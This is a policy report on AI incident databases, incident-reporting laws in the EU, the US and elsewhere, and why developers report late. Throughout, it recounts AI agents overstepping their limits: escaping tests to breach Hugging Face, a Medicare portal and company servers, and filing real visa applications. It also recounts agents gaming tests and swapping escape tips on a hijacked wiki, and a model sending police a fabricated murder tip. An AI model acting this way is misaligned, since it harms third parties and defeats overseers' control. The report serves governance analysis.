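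The MIT AI Incident Tracker runs the AIID's reports through a language-model pipeline built by the company Arcola AI, and collects no incidents of its own. The pipeline rates each incident for 13 types of harm on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Harm Taxonomy*). Mylius (2025) introduced the tracker as a proof of concept in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* while he was a fellow at GovAI. By 18 November 2026, it covered 1,600 incidents (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *How is AI harming us?*).

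The MIT tracker misses any incident that the AIID missed, so a delegate who finds the same trend in both has only one source. The tracker does add a consistent set of labels for nearly every record, which the AIID lacks. The usefulness of those labels depends on how accurately the software classifies the reports.

The best evidence on this is a small test in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two expert reviewers separately classified ten incidents, then settled their differences. The researchers compared eight language models' classifications with the agreed ones. On harm severity, several models matched the agreed classifications at least as closely as the reviewers had matched each other.

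That sounds better than it is, because the reviewers agreed little with each other. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement on the EU AI Act's risk levels was higher, at 0.56, but four of the eight models did worse than chance. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, caught up with the reviewers after the researchers rewrote the instructions. They revised the instructions using the same ten incidents, so the improvement might not carry over to new ones.

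The researchers acknowledge these limits and plan a larger study with incidents held back for testing. For now, a delegate could reasonably use the tracker to find serious incidents to read about, but would be unwise to quote its count of "catastrophic" ones without reading the records.

### One breach, two counts

Under their published rules, AIM and the AIID would probably count the Hugging Face breach differently. Coverage came in at least three waves, after Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July 2026, OpenAI's announcement on 21 July and the longer reports on 26 August.

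AIM's software would probably pick up the story within four days of the first disclosure. It would likely label the story an "incident" because the articles mention an AI agent system and real damage. The summary would come from three early articles, none of which named the developer. OpenAI identified itself as the developer on the fifth day, just too late for AIM to add articles about this to the original entry in the usual way. Those later articles might become a second entry, and the August reports might become a third.

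The grouping step could still prevent this. It compares each new event with existing entries and would group the later stories together if they matched well. But the summaries might be quite different, since one would describe an unknown attacker at Hugging Face and another a failed safety test at OpenAI. AIM could end up with one, two or three entries for a single breach.

The AIID's editors would assign one incident number in July and attach everything else to it as further reports. Once OpenAI came forward, they could fill in the developer and deployer. They would date the incident from the attack, not from the first news of it, and could explain the conflicting dates in a note. The agents' earlier activity in May and June might get a separate record, but only if it met the harm test on its own. The MIT tracker would then process the AIID's record, so the breach would appear in one more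 place without any added evidence.

Mengesha and colleagues found the same differences in real data. To find out how often chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm among users in the United States, they searched both databases for matching entries.

| | AIM, 2024 | AIM, 2025 | AIID, 2024 | AIID, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries | 8 | 77 | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases among them | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

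AIM had 77 entries for 2025, but only three cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and articles about general patterns. Most of the entries were about physical self-harm or the lawsuits that followed, or discussed the problem as a whole. Comparing the raw totals would give an almost tenfold rise from 2024 to 2025, but the number of cases rose only from one to three.

The AIID had fewer entries but more individual cases, partly because its six cases include suicidal thoughts as well as physical harm. Its other six entries for 2025 were three safety tests and three accounts of wider patterns, one of which concerned OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. The researchers used their software to estimate the number of instances behind all 12 entries and got a range of 10,014 to 110,025, nearly all of it from two of the pattern accounts.

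So AIM can record one death as many entries, and the AIID can record thousands of conversations as one incident. Careful editing reduces the duplication but doesn't make an incident a standard unit. A dashboard that used either source should let readers open the entries behind each total, because Mengesha and colleagues could discover what they had counted only by opening them.

### What each offers a delegate

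The databases also differ in how quickly they update, who maintains them and how easily others can reuse the data. "Not established" in this table means no reliable current figure is available.

| | AIM | AIID | AIAAIC | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 19,660 incidents and hazards (5 December 2026) | Incident numbers up to 1697 (21 September 2026) | At least 1,478 entries (2026 study) | 1,600 AIID incidents (18 November 2026) |
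| Delay | Usually one to four days after an event reaches the news | Days to years | Not established | Waits for the AIID, then for processing |
| Languages | International news; the OECD gives no list | Mostly English sources, with some in other languages | Not established | Same reports as the AIID |
| Funding | Support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | Accepts donations; amounts not established | Not established | Coefficient Giving supported part of the June 2026 study |
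| Who does the work | Software, overseen by the OECD and its expert group | Volunteer and other contributors, with human editors from the Responsible AI Collaborative | Not established | Arcola AI's software, with spot-checks by people |
| Reuse | OECD terms; publishers keep rights to their articles | Open-source code; data licence not established | Not established | Not established |

AIM is the only one of the four likely to have an entry for an incident from last week, and the delegate can filter for her own country. The fields that the AIID's editors normally fill in don't include country, so she may have to search the titles and descriptions for place names.

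AIM also covers much more than the AIID, though the totals overstate the difference. In mid-2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AIID. The hazards, more than a third of AIM's entries, were events that could have caused harm but had not, and an unknown number of the incidents were duplicates. The two databases probably also share many news sources, so finding a story in both is weak confirmation that it happened.

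The AIID clearly has more human checking than AIM, because a person has decided that each record describes a particular event. That person has usually not investigated the event, so an allegation can stay unverified for years. People are also not always more consistent than software. When Mengesha and colleagues asked human raters and a language model whether AIID records matched two test questions, the model agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with one another. The test was very small and covered a narrower task than AIM's, but it suggests that AIM's main weakness may be that no one merges duplicates and corrects old entries, more than the quality of its initial labels.

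The AIID is the better starting point for a delegate who needs depth. Its editors keep the full text of each source where they can, and they prefer a court filing or a regulator's notice to a news story if it establishes the facts. They also add later findings to the same record. AIM's short summary draws on three articles from the first few days, which is enough to decide whether a case deserves more attention but not to learn how it ended.

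She will probably need both. She could filter AIM for her country, open the articles and merge the entries that describe the same event, then search the AIID for fuller records and for anything AIM missed. This might take an afternoon for a small country but would be slow for a large one, partly because AIM has no bulk download and lets users export only 100 results at a time.

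## What the law makes companies report

Reporting laws can cover incidents that AIM and the AIID miss, because they require companies to tell a regulator about events that no journalist has heard of. The five reporting duties that matter most for a dashboard are two in the EU AI Act and one each in California, New York and Illinois. Only two of the five applied in early December 2026.

"Frontier" models in this table are the most advanced ones. New York's law, for example, identifies them by the money and computing power used to train them. "Not established" means no reliable information is available.

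| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | What becomes public | Applies now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities | No publication required | No; starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code adds deadlines in days | The EU's AI Office | No publication required | Yes |
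| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | Yearly anonymous totals, from 2027 | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state agency | Not established | No; starts at the beginning of 2027 |
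| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | Not established | Not established | No; starts at the beginning of 2027 |

A government outside the EU has no clear right to any of these reports, even when the people harmed live in its country. The delegate would learn of them only if a company volunteered the information or a regulator published it.

### Serious incidents in the EU

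The EU AI Act requires a report when a **serious incident** occurs. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* summarises the definition. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
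- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This resembles the OECD's definition of an incident, but with a higher threshold. Article 73 also applies only to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The invented case of the father who lost his savings to a voice-cloning criminal counts as an incident under the OECD's definition, but it would probably never appear in an Article 73 report, because a voice-cloning tool isn't normally a high-risk system.

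The Article 73 reporting deadline depends on the harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for everything else. If triage software at a Lyon hospital sent a heart patient home and he died, the software's provider would have at most ten days after learning of the death to tell the French authorities.

No provider has to do this yet. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template when it still expected the duty to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, then postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delegate therefore can't expect any Article 73 figures at the New York meeting in May 2027.

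Article 55 already applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must include possible corrective measures.

The Act sets no deadline in days for this, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. The Code is a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI and other developers have signed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Code allows five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Commission also issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template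 for serious incidents*.

The AI Office has been able to enforce Article 55 since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm WSGR, the office can demand documents, get access to a model, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period, so the rules may not yet cover all of a provider's models.

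### Critical safety incidents in US states

California's SB 53 requires a report of a **critical safety incident**, which Sidhu and colleagues set out as any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
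- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last of these doesn't require anyone to be harmed, so SB 53 is wider than the EU Act in this respect. The category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Under the statute, a risk is "catastrophic" only if it is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

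This creates an odd threshold. A developer that loses control of a model must report the incident if one person breaks an arm as a result, but probably doesn't have to if the model copies a company's private files and nobody gets hurt.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition, which makes the two states' figures easier to add together. An earlier version tied reporting to disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes Illinois's reporting trigger as essentially the same as the one California and New York now share. A developer could therefore have to report one serious case to all three states, so anyone compiling a national total would need a way to identify duplicates.

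### What the US government asked for in October 2026

Federal reporting began to take shape after an AI model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic was testing whether the model could fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted one application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode in October.

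The White House's new task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. Citing an Axios report, Aydogan (2026) writes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. But its statement mentioned no penalties or means of enforcement. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out of a test. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House will probably comply, but it is unclear what would happen to one that refused.

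A few days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to notify the government. The day after that, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their guidance on control incidents. It contains ten voluntary practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit what agents can reach; get staff and procedures ready |
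| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitoring itself |
| Respond | Preserve and analyse evidence; shut down the activity |
| Recover | Confirm and strengthen containment before restarting the agents |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

According to Hoefer, the guidance also creates channels for companies to tell the three agencies about control incidents and near misses. A control incident need not harm anyone, so in that respect the guidance is the broadest of the US schemes. However, it is narrower than the task force's scheme on jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, because the task force wants to hear about those too.

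Reports sent through these channels may be hard to compare. NIST, NSA and CISA advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leave further work on severity scoring for later. One company's "level 3" could be another's "level 1", so a chart combining their scores could be misleading, though an investigator reading both reports could allow for the difference.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test

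GovAI reports that California officials placed the Hugging Face breach below their reporting threshold. The text of SB 53 makes their view understandable. Two of the four events that companies must report involve death or injury, and the breach caused neither. The damage also fell far short of a catastrophe.

The remaining part of the definition covers deception. A lawyer could argue that agents trying to trick the test's scorer were subverting their developer's controls, and that ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deceit. The lawyer would still have to show that the agents' conduct demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

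In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A lawsuit can reveal far more detail than an incident report, but usually much later.

In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, two days before the Office gained its enforcement powers. Anthropic's models had entered three outside organisations' systems.

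On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests that day without naming the recipients (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). She said they covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that such requests are not findings, and there is no public ruling that either company broke the Act.

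Lawyers disagree about whether EU law required OpenAI to report the breach, partly because it happened during a test. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules for this reason. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests.

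An unnamed Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the Commission won't police the testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The breach affected customers in the EU. The policy is sensible, but Article 2(8) doesn't mention escapes. Its exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", which might help the Commission, although legislators seem to have had planned trials in mind.

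A related objection is that Article 55 applies only to models on the market, and OpenAI attributed most of the attack to a prototype it had never released. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, answers that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. It played only a small part in the attack, but the definition of a serious incident covers indirect causes and does not require the released model to have done most of the damage.

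The remaining dispute is about harm. Fischer and Presta doubt that the breach fits any of the Act's four outcomes. They note that the Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but that the guidance isn't binding. OpenAI can't easily rely on this doubt, because it signed a code that sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the breach was reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

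The testing exemption looks like the hardest of these objections for the Commission to overcome. Because OpenAI chose to notify, nobody had to settle the question in July. If the next developer does not notify, the AI Office may have to win the legal argument over the exemption before it can penalize that developer.

### Two more cases, two different choices

OpenAI's later conduct shows how much discretion an unclear threshold gives the company. In spring 2026 its agents took over DSEwiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers, and left about 18,000 messages there. The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) reports that the agents used the site to swap test answers and tips for escaping their restrictions.

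OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report about the hijacked German website. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the law did not clearly require one, since nobody died, infrastructure kept running and the property damage was slight. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed the report on 7 September but did not disclose when it arrived, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

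OpenAI filed no formal report about a third event. Independent researchers alleged that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the other allegations. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be taking a narrow view of what it must report. The same article states that OpenAI had not reported the wiki takeover either, but Regnier's confirmation eleven days earlier that it had is better evidence.

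A count of reports to the AI Office would therefore include the wiki case, where the visible damage was small, but not the RubyGems case, where the facts are in dispute. Another company might have reported the RubyGems case and not the wiki one.

### What the duties miss

If OpenAI's on-call staff had stopped the test when they received the alert on 27 June, Hugging Face would not have been breached. Neither duty now in force would clearly have required a report, although other developers could have used the warning. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

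GovAI recommends making near misses reportable. Hennis notes that the AI Act never mentions near misses, but that developers who signed the EU's Code must consider them when they identify risks, reassess their safety measures and update their reports on a model. They don't have to report each one to the AI Office. Since signatories should already be tracking near misses, requiring them to submit a periodic summary would be a fairly modest addition.

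GovAI would also cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The case for this has become much stronger in 2026, because the Hugging Face breach, the visa applications and Anthropic's three intrusions all came from tests. The case against it is that researchers need room to provoke bad behaviour in a closed environment, and a test designed to make a model misbehave has worked when it does. A rule could exempt whatever a test was designed to elicit, as SB 53 already does for deception, and still require companies to report anything that crossed the boundary of the test.

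Open models are a harder problem because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, and the developer may never learn what the models did. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer would have no logs to examine, and the criminal would be very unlikely to report it.

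Matias and Zhang (2026) use this case to criticise the RAISE Act in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University. They argue that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to the risk from an agent. A modest model with access to a payment system may be more dangerous than a stronger one that can only chat. They would look at an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, and would extend reporting along the whole supply chain, from the developer to the companies that deploy the model.

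That would cover a hospital or bank running an open model, which could at least describe what went wrong. It would do little about the criminal with the worm, so reports about him would have to come from his victims or from internet companies that noticed the traffic.

All these duties also depend on somebody noticing the event. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the wiki takeover. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. SB 53 partly addresses this by having California's emergency office accept reports from the public as well as from developers. A wider law should probably do the same, because the people harmed may be the first to know.

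### The burden of wider duties

More reports mean more work for authorities that have few staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the AI Office has just over 140 staff, with a little over 40 in the safety unit. If developers had to report every near miss from millions of agent runs, that unit could overlook important cases among the trivial ones.

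An attack by an AI agent can already trigger obligations under the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, and under data protection law, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Under NIS2, an organisation within its scope must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. These deadlines apply whether the attacker was a person or an AI system. A large developer can afford a team to meet them, but a small company that deploys an open model may have only one engineer, who is also trying to fix the fault.

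Matias and Zhang worry that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, so they suggest infrastructure that makes reports easier to file. They also warn that reports will be unreliable until common standards exist for writing and analysing them.

These objections seem to count more against sending everything to a regulator at once than against wider reporting duties. Developers could report serious events individually within days and send near misses as a quarterly summary with a few worked examples. The regulator could then ask for the full record of any case that looked important. This would still require a definition of "near miss" that two companies would apply in roughly the same way, and no regulator has yet produced one.

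### India, China, the UK and Australia

Elsewhere, the clearest reporting duties come from general cybersecurity rules. These usually bind the organisation that suffers an attack, not the developer whose AI agent carried it out.

- **India:** Directions issued in 2022 by CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, give organisations six hours to report a cyber incident, and the list of incidents includes attacks on AI systems. The government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 proposed a national database of AI incidents.
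- **China:** Rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical information infrastructure one hour to report a major cybersecurity incident, and most other network operators four hours. China's 2023 measures on generative AI also require providers to report illegal content that they find, so a model's words can trigger a report even when nothing has been attacked.
- **United Kingdom:** The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would expand duties comparable to those in NIS2, according to HSF Kramer. It was still a bill in July 2026.
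- **Australia:** Operators of critical infrastructure must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours.

Requiring victims to report an attack works only if they know about it. When an OpenAI agent entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox, as Fischer and Presta recount. Australia's experience is probably the most relevant for delegates, because most countries are likely to be in the same position, with foreign developers' agents active on their networks and no rule requiring those developers to notify them.

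### What could reach a dashboard

California will be the first to supply figures. SB 53 requires its Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymous, aggregated information about critical safety incidents every year from 2027, and exempts the individual reports from public records requests. The first total could easily be zero, because no known breakout has clearly met the definition. A dashboard showing that zero would need to display the threshold beside it, or readers might conclude that developers in California had few safety incidents that year.

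It will also be hard to keep companies anonymous, because only a handful train frontier models. If California reported that one loss-of-control incident had injured someone, journalists would probably identify the developer within a day. The state may respond by describing incidents so vaguely that delegates learn little.

Redacted summaries would be more useful than totals. A summary could give the main fields of an incident record without the logs or security details, and companies could base it on the reports they prepare after an incident. The federal agencies' tenth practice encourages companies to share information publicly, but it is voluntary. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require developers to share their lessons with the rest of the industry either.

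The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act seeks alignment with the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (AIM) and its reporting framework. National authorities could therefore, in principle, classify their reports in the same categories as AIM, which would allow comparison. They will have no reports to classify until the high-risk rules apply, and would then have to decide to publish them.

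For now, these reporting rules supply almost no information to public dashboards. AIM lists the Hugging Face breach in OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), but that entry relies on news coverage rather than a regulator's file.

Without revealing any secrets, the EU's AI Office could publish how many reports it received each quarter, the type of harm alleged in each and the number of days between discovery and filing. Until it does, a dashboard should mark the EU's figure as "not published".

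## Why companies report late or not at all

A developer is often the only party that knows what its AI agent did, because the logs are on its own servers. When staff find a problem in those logs, the law often lets the company decide whether to tell anyone. That decision depends largely on whether the company expects more harm from reporting or from staying silent.

### The cost of reporting and the cost of silence

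Suppose a developer discovers that one of its agents entered another company's server last month, and nobody outside has noticed. If the developer reports the intrusion, it can expect bad headlines, a regulator's questions and perhaps a lawsuit. It can avoid all of these by staying silent, unless an outsider finds out, in which case it would have to explain both the intrusion and why it didn't report it.

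Reporting is the cheaper choice when

**R < (p × D) + L**

R is the cost to the company of reporting an incident, p is the chance that outsiders discover it anyway, D is the cost to the company if they do, and L is the value the company places on others learning from it. The numbers below are invented, and L is zero throughout.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
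|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 20% × 40 = 8 | Silence |
| A safe harbour removes 4 from the cost of reporting | 6 | 20% × 40 = 8 | Reporting |
| Better outside detection raises the chance of discovery | 10 | 30% × 40 = 12 | Reporting |
| The law adds a fine of 20 for failing to report | 10 | 20% × 60 = 12 | Reporting |
| The law adds a fine of 20 for the incident itself | 30 | 20% × 60 = 12 | Silence |

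A fine for the incident itself discourages reporting, because the company is certain to pay it if it reports but has only a one-in-five chance of paying if it doesn't. A legislature may still want such a fine because it gives companies a reason to prevent incidents, but it would then need a much larger fine for failing to report.

If the company valued shared learning at 3, it would report even at the starting point. But most of the benefit goes to its rivals, so few companies are likely to value shared learning that highly unless their rivals share lessons too.

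The same arithmetic shows why a company might report late. Suppose the chance of discovery is 30%, so reporting has a lower expected cost than silence. Waiting a month lets the company finish its investigation and prepare its answers, which cuts the cost of reporting from 10 to 7. There is a 5% chance that an outsider finds out during that month. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 5% × 40 plus 95% × 7, or 8.65, compared with 10 for reporting today. A fine of 2 for lateness would make reporting today cheaper than waiting.

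Some incidents, such as a lender's software wrongly rejecting applicants, are so hard to detect from outside that these adjustments would barely help. If the chance of discovery is 2%, the lender's expected loss from staying silent is 0.8, and a fine for silence would have to exceed 460 before reporting became the better option financially.

The formula omits the harm that delay does to other people, such as the owner of the server, who can't fix a security hole she doesn't know about. It also assumes the company knows about the incident. If a company stands to lose from reporting, it may prefer not to look closely at its logs.

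### What investors hear

Nobody can count the incidents that companies have hidden, so *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) measures whether companies tell investors about AI incidents that are on the public record.

One study took the 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database (AIID) and kept those it could match to a US company listed on a US stock market. This left 307 incidents at 21 companies, 238 of them at Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft. For each incident, the study searched the annual reports, quarterly reports and announcements of major events that the company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over the next 12 months. The study's main design was registered before the results were calculated.

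| Most specific mention in the filings | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 |
| Only a general warning about a similar technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Many of the general warnings were only loosely relevant. Just 84 of the 278 covered both the technology involved and the type of harm.

Two of the four specific disclosures involved large sums. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that bought and sold homes using an algorithm, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car unit. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI led to a specific disclosure or a mention of legal consequences. Companies seem to include incidents in filings when they cost a lot of money or end up in a legal process,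 although seven cases are too few to test this properly.

The main result looks reliable. Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 randomly chosen incidents from the bottom two rows and found nothing their search had missed. The second row is less reliable, because another coder classified all three of its cases differently.

The study is weak evidence of concealment because all 307 incidents came from the AIID, which lists only incidents that have become public. Securities law mainly concerns what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one bad chatbot answer rarely matters to Alphabet's shareholders. Chincholikar and Chawla state that their result does not show that any company broke the law. They also excluded 243 incidents because the companies involved were private, so the study provides little evidence about developers such as Anthropic, which filed to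 go public only in October 2026.

A dashboard can't rely on securities filings to fill its gaps. Companies have become much more willing to warn about AI in general. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), which covers more than 7,000 companies, found that the share mentioning AI risks in their filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. But *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, concludes that developers and users of AI report too little about specific incidents.

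*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define which AI incidents are important enough to disclose, such as systematic model failures or errors that require compensating many customers. This would probably raise the number of specific disclosures, but only for listed companies and only for incidents that matter to investors.

### Four disclosures in 2026

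Judging whether a company hid an incident requires four dates: when it happened, when the company detected it, when the company told those affected, and when the public learned of it. A long gap before detection suggests poor monitoring. A long gap between detection and notice is harder to excuse because the company already knew about the incident.

| Episode | Event | Detection by the developer | Notice to those affected | Publication |
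|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | Not established | By 9 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October | 9 October |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | 19 June (Australian time) | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
| Google: Gemini intrusions | May | Late July, when its tester told it | Not established | 18 September |

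The police tip came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, made up sample tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The model reached a page about an unsolved murder and told the police that it might have seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

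The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that officials criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. According to the dates Hoefer gives, most of that time passed before anyone at the company noticed the tip, and Anthropic told the police less than three weeks after it found out. The police complaint was still fair, because the department also objected to the slow detection, and a company that sends agents onto the live web should check what they do there.

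The visa applications are harder to judge because the date Anthropic detected them is not public. If Anthropic noticed the first application in May, it had about three months to prevent the other 19. If it noticed nothing until after August, its monitoring failed, but it had nothing to conceal before then.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Some gaps in public records therefore exist because the affected organisations wanted details withheld.

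A company can miss incidents even when it searches for them. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three intrusions into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth intrusion, from January. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

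OpenAI was slow both to detect the Medicare breach and to disclose it. Its agent was researching medical spending when it broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to Australia's parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI then took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

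According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to complete its investigation and then give agencies a detailed account. It has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. This resembles the company in the example that waits a month to prepare its answers. OpenAI may not have wanted to hide anything, but Services Australia was running a vulnerable server in the meantime.

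The Australian government was responsible for the last part of the delay. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the breach was public by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) covered the announcement. The released messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

Google's case gives the clearest comparison between companies. Kerns (2026) recounts in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini models entered three companies' servers in May during a test by the cybersecurity firm Irregular, reportedly without retrieving any information. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular says breaches involving models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all part of one issue, and that it told the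 developers in late July.

Anthropic published its first account on 30 July. Google confirmed its intrusions on 18 September. Fischer and Presta point out that it did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The two companies learned of the problem at about the same time, so slow detection can't explain the seven weeks between their announcements. Google may have told the three affected companies privately, and Irregular may not have given every developer the same details. Still, this is the best evidence in the four cases of a company choosing not to go public.

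By then Google was one of the last big labs without such a disclosure, as Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Each rival's announcement probably made Google's own less embarrassing. It also gave journalists a reason to ask who else had used the same tester, which made discovery more likely.

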